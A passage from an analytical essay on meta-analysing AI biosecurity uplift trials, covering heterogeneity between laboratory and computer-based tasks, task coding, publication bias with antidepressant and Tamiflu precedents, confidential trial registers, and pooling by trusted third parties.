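|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on the computer-based trial | 88% | 57% |
| Pooled ratio | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 2.2 to 5.3 | 0.4 to 10 |

*Q* is 5.7, where chance alone would give about 1. *I*² is 82% and τ² is 1.14.

Neither pooled figure is much use. The fixed-effect ratio comes almost entirely from people answering questions and writing code. Anyone who applied it to laboratory work would expect AI to more than triple the success rate, but the upper limit of the laboratory trial's own interval is 2.6. The random-effects interval includes 1, so anyone summarizing it would report no clear uplift, even though the lower limit of the computer-based trial's interval is 2.63.

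A reader who knows what the participants did has good reasons not to average the results:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Biology questions and programming | Laboratory work |
| Success | A correct answer, or points on a rubric | Passing three laboratory tasks |
| Time allowed | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions |
| Participants | 10 from outside the sciences, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds | Mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields |
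| Safeguards | Ordinary | Safety classifiers off |
| Control arm success | About 5% | 6.6% |

The difference in tasks is the obvious explanation for the gap. An AI can often answer a written question for someone, but it can't do their pipetting. Safeguards are a poor explanation, since switching them off should have raised uplift in the laboratory. But the time limits, participants and definitions of success also differ, and we can't tell from two trials how much each of these contributed.

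### The same trials with the tasks blacked out

Redacting the tasks would leave every number in the calculation unchanged. Someone pooling the results would see two trials of mid-2025 models, both comparing novices with a control group that had only the internet, and both with similar success rates in that group. The trials would appear to measure the same thing, but one found a large effect and the other found none. The difference would look like unexplained noise or a mistake by one of the teams.

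If the tasks stay hidden, running more trials is a very slow way to learn anything. With τ at 1.07 (the square root of 1.14), narrowing the interval for the average to within a factor of 1.5 on either side would take about 27 trials, even if each were large enough to have no sampling error, and the result would still be an average over unknown tasks.

Redaction also hides which risks the trials covered. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that teams have to restrict participants to a particular pathway to make a study feasible, so finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on the others. Three null results on different pathways are much more reassuring than three on the same one. If the reports describe every task only as "a biological misuse scenario", a reader can't tell whether the trials tested different pathways or the same one.

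### A common scale does not make tasks comparable

Converting every result to the same effect measure makes the arithmetic possible, but the size of any measure still depends on the task. The five tasks in the Hong trial show this well, because the same people attempted them with the same AI models. The published differences and ratios imply these success rates:

| Task | Control | AI | Difference in points | Risk ratio | Highest possible risk ratio | Odds ratio |
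|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preliminary skill) | 78% | 82% | 4.2 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 (cell culture) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 12% | 18% | 6.3 | 1.54 | 8.4 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 7% | 10% | 3.8 | 1.58 | 15 | 1.65 |

The AI arm gained about four points on both task 1 and task 5, but the risk ratio is 1.05 for one and 1.58 for the other. Task 1 is close to a ceiling, since its risk ratio can't exceed 1.3. Even the ranking depends on the measure. Task 5 has the largest effect by risk ratio, and cell culture has the largest by odds ratio or by difference. (Most of these differences could be chance, but the same arithmetic would apply to exact rates.)

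Floor effects cause the opposite problem. On one programming task in the Zhang trial, both arms scored zero. The difference and the standard deviation are both zero, so the standardized mean difference is undefined. The task may have been far too hard for everyone, in which case the result is no evidence of whether AI would help a slightly more capable person. If a team reported only "no difference on task X", readers couldn't tell this from a task where both arms did fairly well.

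Standardizing by the spread of scores also makes the effect depend on who took part, because the same gain gives a smaller standardized effect in a more mixed group. For three of the four weapon types, Gupta and colleagues accepted only people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. This rule probably produces a narrower spread than recruiting anyone who calls themselves a novice, and so a larger standardized effect from the same gain.

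The scoring rule can even change the direction of an effect. On task 3 of the Hong trial, the AI arm was behind on final success (ratio 0.85) but ahead on the easier milestone (1.21). On task 4, the ratio was 1.54 for final success and 0.99 for the milestone. Someone pooling the results who received one ratio per task, without knowing which rule produced it, could get an effect in either direction.

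Rubrics also differ between trials in less visible ways. The experts who rated Amazon's attack plans scored each stage assuming all earlier stages had succeeded, whereas the main outcome of the Hong trial required participants to pass all three core tasks. A "probability of success" would therefore mean different things in the two trials. Question format also affects how large the risk ratio can be. Someone guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, which limits the risk ratio to 4. If the question instead asks for every true statement among four, a guesser is right 1 time in 16, which raises the limit to 16.

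Time limits can raise or lower measured uplift. On most of the benchmarks in the Zhang trial, scores with AI rose as people kept working, while the controls' scores stayed largely flat, so a longer limit would have increased the measured uplift. In the laboratory, half of the AI arm had passed the cell culture task by day 31, and half of the controls by day 45. A five-week trial would have ended between those dates and might have produced a different ratio for the same people.

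### Exchangeability

The random-effects model does allow trials to have different true effects, so it may seem to need no task descriptions. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, write the model as two statements:

*y*ᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here *y*ᵢ is the estimate from trial *i*, σᵢ is its standard error and θᵢ is the true effect in that trial. The first line describes sampling error. The second treats the true effects as draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance τ², which requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one trial than in another, so swapping the trials' labels would make no difference.

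The two trials above fail this test if the tasks are public, because most people would expect more uplift on written questions than at a laboratory bench. If the tasks are secret, the analyst has no such expectation, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption given what the analyst knows. But the combined estimate is less useful, because μ is the average over whatever mixture of tasks the teams chose, and nobody chose that mixture to represent the steps an attacker would take.

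The model also pulls each trial's estimate toward the average, more strongly when the trial is imprecise or τ is small. Röver and colleagues describe raising τ from zero to infinity as moving from complete pooling to separate analysis of each study. With τ at 0.5, the estimate for the laboratory trial would move from 0.79 to 1.6, and all of that increase would come from data on people answering questions on a computer. With τ at 1.07, it would move only to 1.0.

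The value of τ matters a lot, and a few trials provide little information about it. With two trials, the analyst has to estimate a variance from a single difference. The Q-profile method, the standard way to put an interval around τ, gives 0.18 to 37 for the two trials. At the lower end, nearly all the true ratios would lie within a factor of 1.4 of the average. The upper end is absurd, but the data can't exclude it. The usual correction to the interval for μ fails for the same reason. With two trials, it replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 12.7, and the interval for the pooled ratio becomes less than 0.0001 to about 70,000.

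### Priors for the variation between trials

A Bayesian analysis can exclude absurd values by starting from a prior distribution for τ, which states how plausible each value is before the data arrive. Röver and colleagues recommend weakly informative priors for small sets of studies, meaning priors that rule out extreme values but otherwise leave the data to decide. One common choice is a half-normal distribution, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. For the two trials, two such priors give these results:

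| Scale of the half-normal prior | τ is 95% likely to be below | Pooled ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.4 | 0.3 to 11 |

Both intervals are believable, but much of the difference in their widths comes from the choice of prior. Röver and colleagues warn that the prior can have this much influence when there are few studies, and that the choice then needs a transparent justification.

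In medicine, analysts can base the prior on how much studies varied in earlier meta-analyses, which is the subject of *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022). Misuse trials have no such archive, but the prior can also come from expert judgement. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) describes a three-stage procedure for obtaining a prior from experts when data are sparse, so that analysts don't have to assume, often implausibly, that all studies share one effect. This could suit redacted trials unusually well, because experts with clearance could read the protocols and state how far apart they would expect the effects to be, and the pooler would receive only their distribution for τ. A good prior for τ helps the combined estimate reflect its real uncertainty, but it can't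 show which tasks have the large effects.

### Coding the tasks

A moderator analysis tests whether effects differ with some feature of the studies, so someone must code that feature for every study. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists features of each experiment, such as the model, the domain, the type of outcome and whether the conversation was interactive, and uses predefined features to look for sources of heterogeneity. Newer methods need even more detail. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis using LLMs* (2026) proposes using a language model to represent each study's characteristics and group similar studies before pooling. A redacted protocol would provide almost none of the detail this method needs.

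A secret task can still have a public code. People cleared to read the protocols could classify each task by a short list of features, such as physical or computer-based work, the format of the answer, and whether success required one step or several. (Who should hold the protocols and codes is a separate problem.) Even one such feature can be worth a lot. Take four invented trials, each with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale:

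| Trial | Ratio | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | Computer-based |
| 2 | 3.0 | Computer-based |
| 3 | 1.2 | Physical |
| 4 | 1.0 | Physical |

Pooling all four trials without the task codes gives a random-effects ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.0 to 3.8), with an *I*² of 80%. When the codes are used to separate the trials, the two computer-based ones pool to 3.5 (2.3 to 5.3) and the two physical ones to 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7), with no variation beyond chance within either pair. The codes therefore let the pooler learn which kind of work the AI helps with, without telling a malicious reader anything about a particular task.

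The raters should work independently and without seeing the results, since a rater who knows that trial 1 found a large effect can find a feature to explain it. They should also publish how often they agreed. Amazon's trial is a partial precedent. It used blinded raters and brought in an additional expert for any plan on which two scores differed by three or more points on the 11-point scale.

The small number of trials limits coding even more. With five trials and five features, some combination of features will fit the results perfectly, even if it is meaningless. Deeks and colleagues advise against this kind of regression with fewer than about ten studies, and there are fewer misuse trials than that with usable effect sizes. For now, raters could realistically code only one or two features, chosen in advance. The weapon domain should probably be one of them, since trials usually disclose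 it and Gupta and colleagues found different results across four domains using the same AI model and general design.

Teams could go further and share the tasks themselves. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that a consortium build standard task libraries, partly so that no organization would have to bear the whole cost. If a restricted library numbered its tasks, two teams could both report using task 17, and someone pooling their results would know the tasks matched without knowing what they were. But a single leak would spoil the task for every team that used it.

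### Measuring difficulty without a description

The control arm's success rate is a tempting substitute for a description of how hard the task was. It needs no clearance, and it avoids relying on expert predictions, which can be poor. Experts and forecasters surveyed about the core tasks in the Hong trial predicted that 12% of controls would succeed, but only 6.6% did.

The two-trial example shows how badly this substitute can fail. About 5% of controls succeeded in one trial and 6.6% in the other, so a pooler who matched trials on control-arm success would have grouped them together. But a rate may be low because the task needs manual skill, because it needs obscure knowledge, or because people ran out of time, and AI would help much more with some of these than with others.

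The control group's success rate is the denominator of the risk ratio, so chance variation in that rate also changes the ratio. Suppose two trials use identical tasks and 10 of 50 people succeed with AI in each, but by luck 3 of 50 controls succeed in one trial and 7 of 50 in the other. The risk ratios are 3.3 and 1.4, so if the control rate is used to judge difficulty, AI appears to help more on harder tasks. Special statistical models can allow for this, but they need more trials than the field has.

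A better approach is an anchor task, a harmless public exercise that every team adds to its own trial. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions from year to year to compare different versions of a test. Suppose AI doubles the success rate on the anchor in two trials, but multiplies it by 4 on the secret tasks in one trial and by 0.8 in the other. The participants and the AI were then probably similar, and the gap comes from the tasks. If the anchor results differ too, at least part of the gap comes from differences in the participants, their skill with AI, the models or the safeguards. Skill with AI could matter a lot. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI may show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

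An anchor task has to be moderately difficult. The preliminary task in the Hong trial would be a poor anchor because nearly four fifths of the controls passed it. Comparing anchor effects precisely also requires many participants. If 60% of 75 people succeed with AI and 40% of 75 succeed without it, the standard error of the log success ratio is 0.17. Two trials of that size could detect a difference between their anchor effects only if one success ratio were at least about 1.6 times the other. Because the anchor is public, later AI models may have been trained on the answers, so teams would need fresh versions of equal difficulty.

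If no codes or anchors are available, the pooler can still count how many trials favoured the AI arm. This avoids the problem of incompatible scales, but the sign test has low power, and the milestone results show that even the direction of an effect can depend on the scoring rule. For the two trials here, the count is one in each direction.

### Pooling tasks within one trial

The Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial shows what pooling can do when the analysts know the tasks. In outline, it gives each person a chance of success *p* on each task:

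ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α + β × AI + *u*

Here α reflects how easy the task is, AI is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, β is the effect of AI on that task, and *u* is the person's general ability. The model is hierarchical, so each task has its own β, but all five come from a common distribution. The estimate for a task with few successes can then use information from the other tasks.

For completing the core sequence of three tasks, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the counts alone. The interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, with a 78% probability that the ratio is above 1. On the log scale, this interval is about half as wide as the one from the counts, which would normally require nearly four times as many people. The estimate also changes from slight harm to modest benefit, because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks.

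The assumptions behind this are much easier to accept within one trial than across trials. The same people attempted all five tasks in the same laboratory, with the same choice of AI models, and the tasks all belong to one workflow. The team also had individual records, which it needed to estimate each person's ability.

The data provided little evidence on how closely the five effects are related. Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. Accounting for differences between people improved the score by more than 50 points, while linking the effects across tasks improved it by less than 2. The other models gave similar pooled estimates but different ones for individual tasks. People could also choose what to work on, and some tasks opened only after they had passed another, so the task effects partly reflect who reached each task.

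A similar model could run on tasks labelled only with numbers. But an analyst has to know what a task is to judge whether it belongs in the same distribution as the rest. If the details are redacted, someone with access to them has to vouch that it does.

### When not to pool

For decisions about misuse, an average across tasks may be the wrong quantity even if every task is public. Someone building a weapon has to complete every step in a chain. Suppose AI makes success ten times as likely on the hardest of six steps and has no effect on the other five. The average ratio, calculated on the log scale, is about 1.5, which sounds modest even though the AI may have removed the main obstacle. Gupta and colleagues conclude from their results that evaluators should assess each domain separately.

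When small trials are listed without being pooled, readers tend to resort to vote counting. A pooler can reduce that risk by printing every effect size with its interval, grouping the results by task code, and averaging only within groups whose tasks a cleared rater has judged comparable. Under this rule, the Hong and Zhang trials can't be combined. A trial with no task code belongs on its own line, since nobody outside the team could interpret how including it changed the average.

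## When whole trials or alarming results stay unpublished

A pooler can list only the trials that somebody has made public. If teams withheld trials at random, the pooled estimate would be less precise but still right on average. The estimate becomes biased when a trial's chance of appearing depends on its result. Write *Y* for a trial's effect size and *p* for its chance of publication, and give every trial equal weight. The average of the published trials will then tend toward

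mean(*Y*) + Cov(*p*, *Y*) / mean(*p*)

If large effects are more likely to be published, the covariance is positive and the pooled estimate is too high, but if they are more likely to be kept secret, the estimate is too low.

Suppose teams run nine trials of equal size. The six published ones have an average log ratio of 0.2, and the three withheld ones average 0.9. A reader of the published trials infers a ratio of 1.22. The full set averages (6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9)/9, or 0.433, which is a ratio of 1.54. Now give every trial a standard error of 0.3 and, for simplicity, let the trials within each group agree exactly:

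| Trials pooled | Random-effects ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six published | 1.22 | 0.96 to 1.55 |
| All nine | 1.54 | 1.23 to 1.94 |

The published trials show no clear uplift, and they agree with each other, so readers see no sign of a problem. More research of the same kind would not help. With 60 trials published and 30 withheld, the interval from the published trials would be 1.13 to 1.32, which excludes the true average.

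### What happened with antidepressants

Selective publication is hard to measure because unpublished trials are usually unavailable to outside researchers. Antidepressants are an exception, since companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the published journal articles.

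| FDA's judgement | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's data. The pooled effect from the journals was 32% larger than the one from the FDA's data.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the standardized effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Two of the negative trials were published only as a single pooled analysis, which handled dropouts differently from the original plan and reached a significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures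 for the same two trials, they got a standardized effect of 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28. A developer that reports one pooled figure instead of its separate trials could similarly make an alarming result look reassuring.

### Which way uplift trials would lean

The 2008 study could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Who kept a drug trial unpublished makes little difference to the direction of the bias, since companies and journals both tend to prefer a large effect. It matters a great deal for misuse trials, because a developer would usually prefer to find no uplift.

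| Pressure | Likely effect on pooled uplift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and researchers prefer striking results | Too high | Selection well documented in medicine; conjecture for misuse trials |
| Security reviewers hold back alarming results | Too low | Industry guidance lets disclosure depend on the result; no public case of a result withheld for this reason |
| Developers prefer reassuring results | Too low | A plausible incentive, which Ho and Berg suspect matters; no documented case |

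Paskov and colleagues established through interviews that some trials will stay unpublished, but not what those trials found. Several worrying results have been published, including the large effect in the Zhang trial and Amazon's finding of material uplift in one domain, so reviewers don't block everything alarming. How much they do block is unknown and can't be inferred from the published trials.

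When developers run their own trials, security concerns and commercial pressure both discourage publishing results that show high uplift, so a pooled estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high. For academic trials, the estimate could easily be too high instead. Both judgements are based on incentives, not on a count of missing results.

### Why the standard corrections fail

Meta-analysts usually look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's effect against its standard error. Precise trials should cluster near the average, and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

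That method depends on small trials being the ones that go missing. A journal may well ignore a small null result and publish a large one, but a security reviewer who worries about a finding has no reason to release it just because the trial was large. Security review would remove trials of all sizes from one side of the funnel plot, and the remaining trials could look symmetrical around the wrong value.

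Even in medicine, funnel plots can fail to reveal unpublished results. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible asymmetry in the published trials of Turner's 12 older drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials had unpublished results. That left an average of about four published trials per drug, too few to show a pattern. Statisticians generally advise against formal tests of asymmetry with fewer than ten trials, and fewer than ten misuse trials have usable effect sizes.

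Differences between tasks can also make a funnel plot asymmetric when no trials are missing. The Hong trial has a low estimate and a large standard error, while the Zhang trial has a high estimate and a smaller standard error. This difference is more simply explained by the setting, since one trial took place in a laboratory and the other on computers, but on a funnel plot it would suggest that imprecise trials with very high uplift are missing.

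Trim-and-fill uses the funnel plot to correct the pooled estimate for missing trials. It removes the outlying small trials from the crowded side, finds the centre of what remains, and then restores those trials along with an invented mirror image of each. A mirror image of the Hong trial around the Zhang estimate would have a ratio of about 22. In the nine-trial example, trim-and-fill would add no trials, because the six published ones are already symmetrical. An analyst who looked for missing null results, as is usual in medicine, might even adjust the estimate downward, away from the truth.

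Selection models describe the withholding explicitly. If *f*(*y*) is the distribution of results across all trials and *p*(*y*) the chance of publishing a result *y*, then the published results follow

*p*(*y*)*f*(*y*) / ∫*p*(*u*)*f*(*u*)d*u*

The analyst chooses a shape for *p*, often a step at P = 0.05, and estimates its height together with the average effect and τ². With ten trials, there may be only two or three results on one side of the step. The step is also in the wrong place if reviewers react to the size of an effect or the nature of the task. If they release nothing above a certain level, the published data contain no information about how many results lie above it or how high they go, so the model's estimates come from the shape the analyst assumed.

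### Selective reporting within a trial

A published trial can mislead in the same way if the team chooses which outcomes to report. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found that, among 105 antidepressant trials, ten negative ones became positive in print because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or switched the main outcome with a secondary one.

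The Los Alamos pilot shows how much room for choice even a tiny uplift trial offers. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published pass/fail results for each of the ten participants, who had up to two attempts at a three-day procedure. Those results support three different ratios:

| Definition of success | With AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio |
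|---|---|---|---|
| All three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| All three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Final product confirmed by a laboratory test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

Because the whole table is public, someone pooling trials can apply a rule fixed in advance. If the team had released only one row, nobody outside it could have known about the others. The second-attempt figures need extra care because experts gave brief guidance to people who were stuck.

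In a larger trial, the effect of choosing which outcome to report is predictable. Suppose a trial has five independent outcomes, each with a true ratio of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale. The lowest of the five estimates will average 1.16 standard errors below the truth, a ratio of about 1.06. A developer that reported only its most reassuring outcome would make the uplift nearly disappear without misstating any numbers. Real outcomes are correlated, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

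Threshold verdicts, like the ones Amazon published, create a subtler problem. If a pooler leaves out every trial that reports only "no material uplift", the remaining trials will give too high an average. Entering those trials as zero effects gives too low an average if the AI did help a little. It is better to treat the verdict as a limit. If the team would have declared uplift for any estimate above *c*, then a negative verdict has the probability

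Φ((*c* − θ)/SE)

where θ is the true gain and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*. With a threshold of 10 points and a standard error of 4, this is 99% for a true gain of 0, 60% for a gain of 9 and under 1% for a gain of 20. The verdict therefore counts strongly against a large gain but hardly distinguishes a moderate one from none. The calculation needs the standard error, and a team that tests many measures would also have to say which one the verdict refers to.

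### Tamiflu and the missing total

The influenza drug Tamiflu shows what can happen when only the manufacturer can see all the trials. By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth, and its health department said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most and perhaps all such claims to a 2003 meta-analysis of ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew of the same ten trials and had concluded they did not show a reduction in complications.

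In December 2009 Roche promised to release the full study reports. It supplied about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total, and gave changing reasons for refusing the rest. At one point it offered the reviewers a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. The European regulator could not fill all the gaps, because it had never received full reports for at least 15 trials. Doshi and colleagues list what outsiders miss without such reports, starting with the total number of trials.

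For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues eventually worked from 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It reduced pneumonia by one percentage point where the diagnosis was unverified, but did not reduce it significantly in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

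The dispute continued after access improved. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by Roche, that found a benefit in people with laboratory-confirmed influenza but none in people whose similar symptoms had another cause. But the two sides could now argue about which patients to count, a question outsiders can assess.

### Uplift trials that were registered, and some that went quiet

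Misuse trials have no complete list like the one the FDA had for antidepressant trials. The clearest case of preregistration is the trial by Hong and colleagues, who registered it before participants started. They registered a separate analysis plan after the start, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm. Readers can therefore see that the team replaced its planned significance test when successes turned out to be rare, and that its more favourable pooled estimate was not planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues mention no preregistration where they describe their design, and Romero-Severson and colleagues mention none for the Los Alamos pilot.

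That pilot also differs from what its partners first announced. In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Los Alamos would test both experts and novices in a laboratory, using the voice and vision features of GPT-4o. The report of December 2025 covers ten novices, five who had only the internet and five who could also type questions to a different model, o1. According to the report, the model was changed because volunteers found the earlier version distracting and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The report does not mention experts. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the novice study as a collaboration with OpenAI, so this is probably the announced project in a reduced form. No result is missing if the partners dropped the expert half before it began, but if they completed it, the pool lacks the only known laboratory data on experts.

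OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions investment in laboratory uplift studies with novices but does not name them, so the reference is too vague to follow up. It may mean the Hong trial, which OpenAI staff helped with, or something unreported. Meta's Llama 4 trial is a clearer gap because the company disclosed the trial but not the result.

### What a register of confidential trials would need

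A public register would settle most of these questions without describing a single task. Each entry, made before the trial starts, could contain:

- an identifying number, the organization responsible and the planned dates;
- the number of people to be randomized to each arm, and the comparator;
- the main outcome in general terms, such as "share completing the whole task", and the effect measure;
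- what the team will publish whatever the result, and by when;
- a cryptographic hash of the full protocol, which stays secret.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so an auditor who later sees the protocol can confirm that nobody rewrote it after the results came in. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the code.

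The publication commitment matters because if a team withholds results only when they are alarming, outsiders can infer that any withheld results were alarming. Some journals address this problem in ordinary research through Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the study takes place. Turner and colleagues say more than 300 journals had adopted or offered this system by 2021. A security board could similarly agree in advance which figures would be safe to publish, whatever the results.

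Medicine's experience suggests that a voluntary register would fill slowly. Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005, after leading journals made registration a condition of publication. Developers mostly report their trials in system cards, so journals have little influence over them, and pressure to register would have to come from funders or the law. Regulators that can demand every trial have a stronger tool. A law would also need enforcement. US law has required registration of many drug trials since 2007, but according to Turner and colleagues, the government has left over $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

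### Bounding the effect of missing trials

Once a pooler knows how many trials are missing, simple arithmetic does better than a funnel plot. With *k* published trials averaging *M* and *m* withheld trials averaging δ, all of equal weight, the full average is (*kM* + *m*δ)/(*k* + *m*). For the six published trials with a ratio of 1.22, the result is:

| Withheld trials | Their ratio is 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.46 | 4.0 |
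|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 2.21 |

Arm sizes show which row to use. Three withheld trials, each twice the size of a published one, count roughly as six.

The last column can serve as a worst case. If a quarter of the controls succeed, the ratio can't exceed 4, so three withheld trials could raise the average to 1.81 at most. The bound is much weaker for hard tasks. With a control success rate of 5%, each ratio can be as high as 20, and the average could reach 3.1.

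A pooler can also turn the question round and ask how many withheld trials it would take to change a decision. To bring the average up to a log ratio *T*, the number is

*m* = *k*(*T* − *M*) / (δ − *T*)

If the decision changes at a ratio of 1.5 and withheld trials average 2.46, the result is 2.5 trials, so three withheld trials would be enough to change the decision. If the decision changes at a ratio of 2 instead, it would take 15, which is more than anyone is likely to have run in secret.

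Expert predictions can be a poor guide to choosing δ. The experts and forecasters surveyed about the Hong trial's core tasks expected success rates that imply a ratio of 2.25, but the trial found 0.79. A pooler should therefore show the whole table and mark the part that is possible given the known arm sizes and control rates.

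## Pooling by safety institutes and other trusted third parties

A pooler with access to the withheld trials would not have to guess their results. Developers are unlikely to publish those trials, but several already show confidential material to outside evaluators. A trusted third party could go further by collecting confidential data from several developers and research groups, analysing all the trials together, and releasing only the kinds of result that everyone had agreed to beforehand.

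### Attestations about single studies

The nearest existing practice deals with one evaluation at a time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should leave it out, give it to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about it, called an attestation. STREAM has 28 criteria, each worth a point, half a point or nothing, and a developer that obtains an attestation loses no points for the omission.

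STREAM covers benchmarks, in which evaluators put questions or tasks to the model alone. McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting the standard is not enough for an uplift trial, and offer only preliminary advice on such trials in an appendix. Several criteria would still apply almost unchanged, such as stating the result's uncertainty, which safeguards were on, and whether the team set its thresholds before the test. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

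*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 to meet. Sixteen of these were met at least in part by one or more reports, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question and saying what evidence would disprove the conclusion.

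Each report on its own did much worse than the three combined. On one virology test, for example, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so most other reports are probably less complete. Reed and colleagues excluded uplift trials because STREAM does.

A third party that attests to withheld results can also disagree with the developer. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other confidential data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review covered AI that speeds up AI research, but a biosecurity group could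 review an uplift trial in the same way.

Attestations of individual trials cannot replace a pooled estimate, even if they are accurate. Suppose three institutes each examined one of the invented trials A, B and C, and each truthfully attested that its trial was sound and had found no significant difference. Readers could only count verdicts and would not see the pooled risk ratio of 1.66. The institutes might also define material uplift differently, and none could judge whether the three tasks were comparable, because each would have read only one protocol.

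A small change would make attestations far more useful. The attesting body could confirm the number of people randomized to each arm, the effect size and its standard error, the comparator, and a general code for the type of task. For example, if ten trials each have ten people per arm and the standard deviation of the scores is half the mean, each trial alone estimates its ratio of means only to within a factor of about 1.55 in either direction. Pooling the trials would estimate the average ratio to within a factor of 1.15 if they all share one true effect, or 1.26 if the true effects vary with a τ of 0.3.

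### How the FDA pooled confidential drug trials

Medicine has a precedent for the full procedure. In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave the FDA an analysis in which one of its antidepressants increased suicidal behaviour in children. The agency asked the makers of eight other drugs to search their own trials for similar cases, and later worried that the first searches had missed some. Ten outside experts then classified the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug. In the 24 pooled trials, about 4% of young people on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo (Laughren, 2006, *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*). The agency's advisers asked it to repeat the process for adults.

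*Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) describes how the FDA asked eight companies for individual participant data from every completed placebo-controlled trial with at least 20 people per arm. The FDA also asked for a list of all known trials, with reasons for any the company planned to leave out, and then told the companies which trials to include.

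The FDA left the companies to find and classify the events because there were so many participants, but it prescribed the method. All the companies searched their records for the same text fragments and reported even the false hits (a search for "gas" also finds "epigastric pain"). They removed anything that might bias the classification, such as the treatment, from the description of each event. Three trained raters then classified each event independently.

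| | Trials |
|---|---|
| Submitted by the companies | 406 |
| Duplicates | −6 |
| Fewer than 20 people in an arm | −23 |
| No records for individual participants | −3 |
| Antidepressant combined with an antipsychotic | −2 |
| Analysed | 372 |

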